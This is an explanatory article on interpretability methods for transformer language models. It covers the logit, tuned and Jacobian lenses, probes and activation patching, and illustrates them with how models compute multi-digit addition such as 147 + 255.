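# The logit lens and the future lens, and what they reveal about arithmetic in transformers

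## How a transformer turns an arithmetic prompt into digits

The logit lens and the future lens are methods for reading a language model's internal vectors before it produces its output. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which pass a row of vectors through a stack of similar layers. The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the stack and shows which piece of text the model would produce if it stopped there. The future lens tests whether the same vector also predicts text further ahead. Researchers use both, alongside other tools, to work out when a model reaches an answer during its computation.

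Addition suits that question well because anyone can check the answer, each digit follows from the operands by a short rule, and the rule works from right to left while the model writes from left to right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, illustrate the difficulty this order creates with the prompt "147 + 255 =", whose answer is 402.

### Tokens

Before a transformer sees any text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in where the cuts fall. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models, give every digit its own token. For them the prompt is the sequence 1, 4, 7, +, 2, 5, 5, = and the answer comes out as three tokens: 4, then 0, then 2. Meta's Llama-3-8B has tokens for numbers of up to three digits. Its prompt is 147, +, 255, = and its whole answer is the single token 402. (These lists ignore spaces. *Categorical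 Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts four tokens for the number 100 in Mistral, because the tokeniser puts a leading-space token in front of the three digits.)

Both schemes replaced plain byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text and treats digits like any other characters. As a result, 710 may get its own token while 711 does not, as Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts*. GPT-3 used this method. PaLM, the first two Llama generations and Mistral moved to single digits, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved to chunks of three. Models still differ. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the single-digit models, and OpenAI's open GPT models and the newer Llama versions among those with a token for every number of one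 to three digits.

Where the token boundaries fall in long numbers can affect a model's accuracy at addition, independently of how hard the sum is. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), so 8302080 becomes 830, 208, 0. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do the same, and Singh and Strouse measured the effect on accuracy. On additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right with the default grouping and 97.8% when commas forced the groups to start from the right. Most of the gap came from sums that are longer than their operands. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, for example, the first answer token, 118, covers different columns from the first operand tokens, 830 and 352. Accuracy on such problems fell to 8.25% with the default grouping, and the model typically got the first three digits right but the fourth, the first digit of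 the second token, wrong.

### One pass through the network

The model first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token. In the largest GPT-2 model, to take the figures in the blog post *interpreting GPT*, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers. Every layer then updates the vector at every token position. The vector for one position after one layer is a hidden state. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in one line, leaving out normalisation:

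$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention block, and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. The layer adds both outputs to the old state. This running sum at one position is called the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. For position $i$, it computes weights only for positions up to and including $i$, transforms the states there, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations. The MLP works on each position separately.

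In the prompt "147 + 255 =", the state at "=" starts with no information about either operand, because its embedding is the same whatever numbers precede it. Any information about 147 and 255 has to reach it through attention. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found where this happens in Llama 3 8B by swapping the outputs of single blocks between two prompts that differed in one operand. Information about the second operand reached the last position at layer 15, and information about the first at layer 16. A claim that the state at "=" holds the sum well before these layers would therefore need an explanation.

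After the last layer comes the output head. It normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$,

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

so every probability is positive and they add up to one. The model writes the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities.

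Outputs run one position ahead of inputs. Training pushes the state at position $i$ towards a prediction of the token at position $i+1$, so the state at the last 5 of the prompt predicts what follows the 5, and the state at "=" predicts the first token of the answer. In Mistral or Gemma that token should be 4. Once the model has written it, the 4 joins the text as a new position with its own embedding and its own hidden states, and a further pass produces the next prediction from there. The state at "4" predicts 0, and the state at "0" predicts 2. The probability of the full answer is a product:

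$$P(402 \mid \text{prompt}) = P(4 \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(0 \mid \text{prompt}, 4) \times P(2 \mid \text{prompt}, 4, 0)$$

For Llama-3, the only factor is the probability of the token 402 at "=". *Modular Arithmetic* concludes that the two kinds of model learn different tasks. Llama-3 must finish the addition in a single pass, while a single-digit model only has to find the next digit and can leave the rest to later passes.

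A transformer can reuse earlier computation when it writes a later digit, but nothing in the architecture forces it to. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so appending the 4 doesn't change the states at "=", and later positions can still attend to them. A model could therefore compute the tens digit at "=", before it is needed, and retrieve it one position later. It could also compute each digit afresh from the operands, and the output text would be the same.

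### The sum by columns

Schoolbook addition starts with the units. In each column, the raw sum is the sum of the operands' digits before any carry; the term comes from Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*. The carry is what one column passes on to the next column to its left. Number the columns from the right, with $i = 0$ for the units, and write $r_i$ for the raw sum, $c_i$ for the carry coming in and $s_i$ for the digit of the result. Then

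$$s_i = (r_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{r_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_0 = 0$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For 147 + 255 this gives:

| Column | Raw sum | Carry in | Total | Result digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 = 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With two operands a carry is 0 or 1. With three it can also be 2.

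This example is hard because the digits in the tens column add up to 9, so that column produces a carry only if it receives one from the units. If the last digit of the prompt changes from 5 to 2, the units add up to 9 instead of 12, and the answer becomes 399 instead of 402. Changing one digit of the prompt therefore changes all three digits of the answer.

A single-digit model has to write the hundreds digit first. Choosing between 3 and 4 requires the carry into the hundreds, which in this case begins in the units, two columns to the right. The model hasn't written the units digit yet, so any work on the units must happen in the hidden states at "=" and the positions before it. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that models take a shortcut and use only the next column to predict the carry.

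Llama-3 avoids the problem of order for three-digit answers because it writes all three digits as one token, though it still needs both carries to pick the right token. The problem returns with longer numbers. *The Lookahead Limitation* includes the prompt "231234 + 124514 =", which Llama-3 answers with the tokens 355 and 748. The first token depends on whether the last three columns produce a carry, but the model has to write it before it writes the second token.

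### Present, readable, used

The claim that a model "already knows" the tens digit at "=" could mean three things, each requiring different evidence. First, the digit could be present in the hidden state, so that some procedure can recover it from the vector. Second, the output head could be able to decode it, so that applying the head to that state gives the correct token a high score. Third, the model could use the digit, so that changing its value in the state would change the output.

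To test whether a hidden state contains information about a quantity, such as the tens digit, researchers usually train a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts the quantity from the state. If the probe predicts well on problems outside its training set, the state carries that information. The probe has to be small because a powerful classifier could take the operands from the state and do the addition itself.

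The token position from which the state is taken also matters. Baeumel and colleagues, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any of the answer. Wen and colleagues take a state at every answer digit the model generates. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe for a result digit will succeed trivially at a token that already contains the digit. It therefore leaves result-digit probes at answer positions out of its main analysis and keeps only the probes for carries, which the written digit does not directly reveal.

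Even a clean success does not show that the model uses the decoded information, a point the explainer *J-Space* (2026) makes about linear probes in general.

The logit lens applies the output head to a middle state. This needs no training, but it is a narrower test. At "=", the head only scores candidates for the next token. In Mistral or Gemma, a head that works well should score 4 highest there. A low score for 0 is very weak evidence about whether the state contains the tens digit, because 0 would be the wrong token to write next. Llama-3 has a different problem because its vocabulary has no token for "a three-digit number with 0 in the tens", only ninety tokens for specific numbers of that kind, such as 402 and 507. A state could clearly encode the tens digit while the head still spreads its probability over many of these tokens.

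To test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, researchers have to interfere with the computation. They most often use activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the state from the same layer and position in a run on another prompt. If the output moves towards the other prompt's answer, the state at that layer and position carries information that the model uses to tell the two prompts apart. According to *PatchLens* (2026), the basic experiment takes one pass on each prompt and a third on the second prompt with the replacement in place.

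The prompts 147 + 255 and 147 + 252 would make a sharp test for a single-digit model. Researchers would run the second prompt, whose answer should begin with 3, and replace its state at "=" with the state from the first. If the model then writes 4, the inserted state was enough to transfer the effect of the units digit. That state may have held a finished carry, or only the information that the last digit was a 5, leaving later layers to do the sum. Patching the last layer is certain to work, because the output head receives only the inserted state. The informative result is the earliest layer at which the effect appears, so researchers repeat the patch at every layer.

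The direction of a patch also determines what it tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying a state from a run with the right answer into a run on an altered prompt tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying from the altered run into the correct run tests whether the original state is necessary to keep the answer. Neither result implies the other. They also warn against reading too much into a patch that has little or no effect, because some models have backup components that partly compensate when a patch disrupts the usual ones.

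## How the logit lens reads a middle layer

Unlike activation patching, the logit lens needs only one prompt and leaves the run alone. For the hidden state $h_i^{l}$ at position $i$ after layer $l$, the output head gives the reading

$$q_i^{l} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_i^{l})\right)$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $q_i^{l}$ holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The procedure has three steps:

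1. Run the model once and save the hidden state at every layer and position.
2. Apply the formula to one saved state and look at the most probable tokens.
3. Repeat for the other saved states.

Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so the eight tokens of "147 + 255 =" give 256 readings from a single pass. Only the 32 readings at "=" concern the first digit of the answer, because the other positions predict tokens already in the prompt.

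Some descriptions omit the final normalisation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for instance, gives the formula as $W_U h$. The omission can change which token ranks first, because the normalisation rescales the whole state and also weights each coordinate by a learned factor.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the lens from the residual stream. The last hidden state is the middle one plus everything the later layers add. In the notation used above, with $L$ layers in all, the model's real logits are

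$$W_U \, \mathrm{norm}\left(h_i^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} (a_i^{k} + f_i^{k})\right)$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' updates to zero, so a reading shows what the model would output if those layers added nothing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the resulting scores pseudo-logits. The later layers do add something, so the reading is not a prediction of the model's actual output.

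### Measures

Researchers usually reduce each reading to one or two values and plot them on a grid of layers and positions. The simplest choice is the top token, the one with the highest probability, but it doesn't show whether the answer ranked third or thirty-thousandth.

The rank of the final answer separates those cases. The final answer is the token that the model puts first after its last layer, and its rank at an earlier layer is its place in that layer's reading. Rank 1 means that the middle layer's top token already matches the output.

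The third usual measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares whole distributions. If $p$ is the final distribution and $q^{l}$ the reading at layer $l$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q^{l}) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q^{l}(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the reading matches the final distribution exactly, and it grows when the reading gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the final distribution. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

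Used this way, the rank and the divergence both measure a layer against the model's own output, so a model can converge as smoothly on a wrong sum as on the right one. A study of arithmetic therefore also needs to measure how strongly the lens favors the correct digit. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) records the probability that the lens gives to the correct intermediate value in a chain of polynomial calculations. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a margin, the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit among the other tokens, which is positive only when the correct token has the highest logit.

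A looser test is whether the value appears among the top ten tokens. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) uses this test to check whether a model computes 3 × 3 = 9 on the way to answering "2 + 3 * 3 =", and accepts several written forms of a number, such as "11" and "eleven". The test is lenient for one-digit values, because once a state indicates that some digit comes next, the ten digits could fill the top ten, including the right one.

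A statement that a model "has the answer by layer 15" could mean that the top token is first correct at that layer, or that it stays correct from that layer on. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) records both layers for each prediction. In tests where GPT-2 answered questions about several documents, the gap between the two layers was widest on average when the relevant document was in the middle.

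### The first readings, on GPT-2

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. The main example applies it to the largest, 48-layer GPT-2 model as the model processes part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. GPT-2 can't have memorised the abstract because the model is older than the paper.

The first layers often gave nonsense, such as "Garland". The next layers gave tokens of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, which the later layers refined. Some tokens skipped a phase. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the reading was "oreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. After "model with 175", the reading moved from "million" to a comma, which was the model's own incorrect prediction; the abstract has "billion". In most cases the model's final choice already ranked near the top by the middle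 layers, even when another token still ranked first.

The input tokens disappeared from the readings almost at once. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so applying the lens to a bare embedding roughly returns the input token. After a single layer, the reading looked closer to the final output than to the input, as measured by KL divergence. At first nostalgebraist concluded that the model immediately discards its input and then works in terms of predictions.

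A reader then pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, because it changes when the two distributions are swapped. The plots therefore did not establish that the path began with a sudden jump. When nostalgebraist measured from the input instead, the jump was still there but much smaller. "Discarded" was also too strong a word for what happened to the input tokens, which often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. Those ranks are too low to appear in a list of top tokens but well above the middle of the vocabulary.

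Another test used two sentences about the word "plasma", both containing the phrase "when people say". At the second "say", GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks low until the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, since a rule as simple as "keep repeating" would have produced the word much earlier.

Two explanations fit the late appearance. The state at "say" may carry the word through many layers in a form that the output head cannot decode, or attention in one of the last layers may copy the word from its first occurrence. The plots slightly support the second explanation, because the input token stayed unusually readable at the first "plasma", so a late layer could have copied it from there. The lens alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and patching the state at "say" layer by layer would be a better test.

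### Why it can work, and why it need not

The output head is trained to decode only the last layer's states, yet it can partly decode those of layer 20. To explain this, nostalgebraist offered two facts about transformers.

One possible reason the logit lens can read a middle layer is the residual connection. Each layer adds its output to the old state, so a coordinate keeps its meaning from one layer to the next unless changing it reduces the training loss. Another is weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights. Suppose a change of size 4 needs weights of total size 4. Making the change in one layer incurs a penalty of 4² = 16, while splitting it equally across four layers incurs a penalty of 4 × 1² = 4. Training therefore favours many small steps, and states in the middle of the network tend to lie on the way to the final one. If this account is right, the input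 should fade gradually, but nostalgebraist acknowledged that the plots did not show this.

Neither fact guarantees that the lens will work on a given model. As nostalgebraist also noted, a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vectors at each layer, and the lens would fail on it.

In a toy model with two tokens and no normalisation, a hidden state has two coordinates. The unembedding row for the token "4" is (1, 0) and the row for "3" is (0, 1), so the first coordinate is the logit of "4" and the second is the logit of "3". The state (3, 1) gives "4" a probability of $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{1})$, or 0.88. One layer then rotates every state by 90 degrees, which sends $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$, and a later layer rotates it back.

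| Stage | State | Probability of "4" | Probability of "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rotation | (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| After the rotation | (−1, 3) | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| After the reverse rotation | (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The model outputs "4", as it would without the rotations. Applying the logit lens between the rotations gives "3", with a higher probability than the model ever assigns to "4", and a KL divergence of 4.6 bits. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original state exactly.

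Residual connections do not prevent this. A layer can rotate (3, 1) to (−1, 3) by adding (−4, 2), and the later layer undoes the change by adding (4, −2). The lens misreads the rotated vector because it skips the second addition.

### Failures on other models

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and tried passing the middle state through the model's last layer before the output head. This helped only partly, and Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

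They had similar trouble with the open models BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top token was often the input token, which almost never appeared in GPT-2. The input therefore disappears early in some transformers but not in all of them.

The lens's probabilities can be misleading even when its output is readable. A predictor is well calibrated if the tokens it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out right about 80% of the time. Belrose and colleagues tested the weaker requirement that the lens and the final layer give each token the same average probability over a large sample of text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

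With a bias this large, changes in the lens's output across layers are not reliable evidence that the model's prediction is changing. If the lens underestimates the probability of "4" in early layers whatever the prompt, that probability may rise in later layers only because the bias is fading. Prompts with other correct answers provide a control, because a fading bias would raise the probability of "4" on those too.

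Belrose and colleagues trace the problem partly to the sum that the lens sets to zero. If later layers in the toy model add (0, 2) to every state, the final layer depends on this constant, and a reading taken before it is added will always score "3" too low. They also found that the statistics of hidden states drift apart with depth and that a few coordinates with very large variation can dominate some layers but not others.

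Newer work shows the same weakness in the middle layers. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, applied the raw lens to what individual units write into the residual stream of a 12-layer model. Decoding accuracy in the middle layers was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 after a trained linear correction. The model is small and has an unusual design, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* similarly attributes the lens's uninterpretable early-layer readings to the assumption that all layers use the same coordinates.

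Early readings often differ from the model's final prediction, even when the lens corrects for the change in coordinates between layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a trained lens because they considered the raw one unreliable. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early top tokens had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call them statistical guesses by the model. The lens could also produce this pattern itself, because a lens trained to match the final output would predict common tokens when a state holds little information. They report tests meant to confirm that the result reflects the early layers themselves.

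The raw lens is still widely used because it takes little compute and needs no training data. Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, automated it for newer models such as Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses the standard version and discusses that choice among its limitations. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, measure only the last ten layers, where they found coherent readings, and count a top token only if its probability exceeds 0.1.

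### One token at a time

The logit lens ranks single tokens, but many concepts that a model might represent span several tokens. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-8B for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model should first infer "black hole". At layer 24, the Jacobian lens, a corrected relative of the logit lens, ranked "black" eighth, but that token could also be the start of "black coffee". The logit lens has the same limit because it also scores one vocabulary entry at a time.

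In the workshop that preceded *PatchLens*, a participant looking for gender stereotypes gave a model the prompt "king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked high in several readings before the last layer, where the top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The high rank of "steward" hints at a stereotype, but one prompt and a two-letter fragment are weak evidence.

How hard the fragments are to read depends on the tokeniser. Gurgurov and colleagues illustrated Hindi script with the older Llama-2-13B because its vocabulary has whole characters, whereas Llama-3 splits them into bytes, which makes the readings hard to follow. Spelling variants are easier to handle. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reads off "yes" and "no" by adding the probabilities of each word with and without a leading space or capital letter and, for Qwen, of its Chinese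 equivalents.

The logit lens is awkward to use on numbers. When Mistral processes "147 + 255 =", a high score for 4 at "=" fits the correct answer, 402, but it fits every other number that starts with 4 equally well, including 47, 499 and 4,000. Studies with longer answers often track only the first token, as *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* does for open-ended questions. For a sum like this one, that would test only the leading digit.

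Gupta and colleagues instead examined each token of an answer such as "New York City" at the step where the model writes it. They found that the second and third tokens become readable at earlier layers than the first. Doing the same for 402 would show at which layer the 0 becomes readable once the 4 is in the text, but not whether the model had already computed the 0 at "=".

### Decodable, present, used

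A token can rank high in a middle layer without the model ever writing it. When Llama-2-13B transliterates the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Hindi script, Gurgurov and colleagues found pieces of the word in Latin letters between layers 20 and 40, before the Hindi characters appeared. They also showed, on other prompts and models, that swapping the outputs of as few as five attention heads changes the script of the output. This identifies heads that control the script, but it doesn't establish whether the model needs the Latin spelling as an intermediate step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the lens readings are correlational, so they can't establish this either.

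The lens can also track a correct answer that the model doesn't end up giving. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies it twice per layer in a letter-counting task, before the attention block and before the MLP, to find where the model suppresses the correct count.

A missing token is harder to interpret than one that appears. Kongmanee points out that if the lens decodes the right answer, the state encodes it along a direction that the output head uses. But the answer may still be in the state when the lens fails to decode it. We can add a third coordinate to the toy model to hold the tens digit of the sum, so that the state becomes (3, 1, 7), and set the rows for "4" and "3" to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Both rows are zero in the third coordinate, so its value doesn't affect the probability of "4", which is still 0.88. A later layer or position could still use the 7.

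*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) reports something close to this in real models. Qwen3-8B had to count the animals of one kind in a short passage. Linear probes on middle layers explained over 99% of the variation in the count (R² > 0.99). But the directions that encoded the count were almost perpendicular to the output head's rows for the digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. A logit is the dot product of the state and a token's row, so a direction perpendicular to that row adds nothing to the logit. At the last layer, where the lens reading is the model's output, the correct digit had a median rank of about 55,000 in a vocabulary of 152,000.

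The probes used an average of the states at the words being counted, but the model answers from the last position, so the full count may never have reached that position. The probes also reached an R² of 0.977 at layer 0, so they may have picked up something simpler than a finished count. Still, the digit's low rank would have been a poor reason to conclude that the model contained no information about the number.

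A model may compute a value that never ranks high in the logit lens's output, so *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* follows its top-ten search with a trained probe. Probes can also decode a value several layers earlier than the logit lens. In a 36-layer model, Wen and colleagues could decode digits with probes from about layer 24, but with the logit lens only from about layer 30.

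## How tuned and Jacobian lenses correct the reading

Training a probe requires choosing a quantity, such as the tens digit, and labeling examples of it. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens need no labels. Both transform the hidden state before passing it to the unchanged output head. Their transformations come from different sources, so a high score means something different for each lens.

### The tuned lens

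Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in 2023 by repairing two faults of the logit lens. Where the logit lens sets the later layers' updates to zero, they put a constant vector $b_l$, which they learned separately for each layer. To correct for the drift in coordinates, they added a learned matrix $A_l$. The reading of a state $h^{l}$ becomes

$$\tilde q^{\,l} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(A_l h^{l} + b_l)\right)$$

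An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. In the toy model of the previous section, the matrix $A_l$ could undo the rotation, and the constant $b_l$ could supply a vector such as (0, 2) that later layers always add.

The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, so as to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's reading:

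$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde q^{\,l}) \right]$$

Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens to match the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. They chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning things the model hasn't learned, which is a risk when researchers train a probe on correct answers.

Each map starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and training a full set of maps took less than an hour on eight A40 graphics cards. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but this took much more training and often gave worse predictions.

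The tuned lens was tested on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest at 20 billion parameters. The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a reading gives to the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower is better. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every comparison, and its perplexity varied less between independently trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave plausible predictions at layers well before the logit lens became readable and removed most of the logit lens's bias.

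The choice of lens can change a conclusion about when a model settles on an answer. Belrose and colleagues defined a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. They expected prompts that Pythia 12B learned late in training to need more layers, and tested for this correlation on 11 multiple-choice tasks. The tuned lens gave a stronger correlation than the logit lens on eight of them. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens, which supports their expectation, and −0.340 with the logit lens, which contradicts it.

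The correction doesn't always matter much. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no sign of a significant effect on its results, though it trained the tuned lens only once and sampled few layers.

### Does the lens rely on what the model relies on?

A lens could predict a model's output well from features that the model does not use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the hidden state whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then repeatedly for the most influential direction perpendicular to those already found. They removed a direction by setting the state's component along it to that component's average value. Then they removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers.

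At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model.

They also tested on Pythia 160M whether a lens's output changes in the same way as the model's. They replaced the part of a state along the ten most influential directions with the same part from another text, and compared the resulting changes. The tuned lens agreed with the model somewhat better than the logit lens did at every layer, and agreement was higher in later layers.

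Both tests start from directions that matter to the lens, so they would not find a direction that the lens ignores. Training does little to make the tuned lens use information that affects only later tokens. If the state at "=" holds the tens digit of 402 for use one step later, a lens could score perfectly on these tests without ever showing that digit.

### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compute its matrix from derivatives instead of training it.

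Take the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$ and add a small vector $\delta$ to it. The later layers carry the change forward, and the final state at position $t'$ shifts by approximately

$$\Delta h_{t'}^{L} \approx \frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{l}} \, \delta$$

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the rate at which coordinate $a$ of the final state changes with coordinate $b$ of the middle state. Only outputs at or after $t$ can change, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

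A transformer isn't linear, so the Jacobian depends on the prompt and the position, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes. On any single prompt it mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use of that word in the text. Gurnee and colleagues average to isolate the general tendency:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{l}} \right]$$

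The average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. It gives one matrix per layer, and the reading is

$$\mathrm{lens}(h^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(J_l h^{l})\right)$$

Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

Computing $J_l$ takes one backward pass, the procedure used to find gradients in training, for each coordinate of the final state and each prompt. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a Jacobian lens computed from ten prompts beat the other two lenses, and more prompts improved it modestly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model, they take derivatives of the state one layer before the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

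Each row of $W_U J_l$ is a direction in the hidden state that belongs to one token. Apart from normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of that direction with the state. (Gong and colleagues write out the version that includes the normalisation's learned factors.)

The derivative of a constant is zero, so in the toy model $J_l$ would undo the rotation but miss the added (0, 2). The calculation also holds the text fixed, so if a change to the state would have made the model write a different digit, $J_l$ leaves out that digit's effect on later outputs.

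Most pairs in the average also have $t'$ later than $t$. A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs with $t' \ge t$, and $t'$ equals $t$ in only 128 of them. Each same-position pair probably still contributes more than the average pair, because the residual connection carries a change directly to the final state at its own position, while only attention can carry it to later positions.

### The next token or any later one

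| Lens | Output head receives | Origin of the map | Outputs that determine the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $h$ | None | None |
| Tuned lens | $A_l h + b_l$ | Training to match the final distribution | Next token |
| Jacobian lens | $J_l h$ | Average derivative over a set of prompts | Next token and later ones |

The prompt "147 + 255 =" in Mistral shows how this difference could affect the reading of a sum. Suppose the state at "=" contains one direction that raises the score of 4 only at the next output, and another that raises the score of 0 only at the output after that. Suppose also that both directions behave this way in ordinary text, since $J_l$ comes from ordinary text. Averaging over these two outputs halves each direction's effect, so a state that contains both equally gives equal scores to 4 and 0. The tuned lens would show only the 4, because the second direction doesn't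 help to predict the next token.

The Jacobian lens can therefore show a digit before the model outputs it, but it doesn't indicate which place the digit fills. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of models that pass the state through the same layers repeatedly, makes the general point that the lens has no position index because it averages over positions. A 0 near the top of the ranking could be the tens digit, the units digit or part of some intermediate number. A digit that fills two places, like the 2 in 422, appears only once in the ranking.

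Gurnee and colleagues also computed one version for the present output alone and another for later outputs alone. The second still averages over outputs at every distance, so it couldn't separate tens from units either.

The tuned lens has a different problem when a model reaches its answer through a step it never writes, because it can rank the final answer above that step. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, the model has to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens's top token moved from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" lower in the ranking at some layers.

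The model may not have finished computing "red" by layer 38, even though the tuned lens gives it that early. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens detects early signs of what kind of token will come and then outputs the most likely token of that kind. Similarly, a lens that has learned what usually follows certain operands may give the right digit of a sum before the model has computed it.

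In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses invited by Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why derivatives avoid this. A fitted map gives the best guess about the final state when the model is "thinking about" basketball, so it includes whatever later layers usually compute. A derivative measures only the effect of a tiny increase in the basketball representation, too small to set off much further processing.

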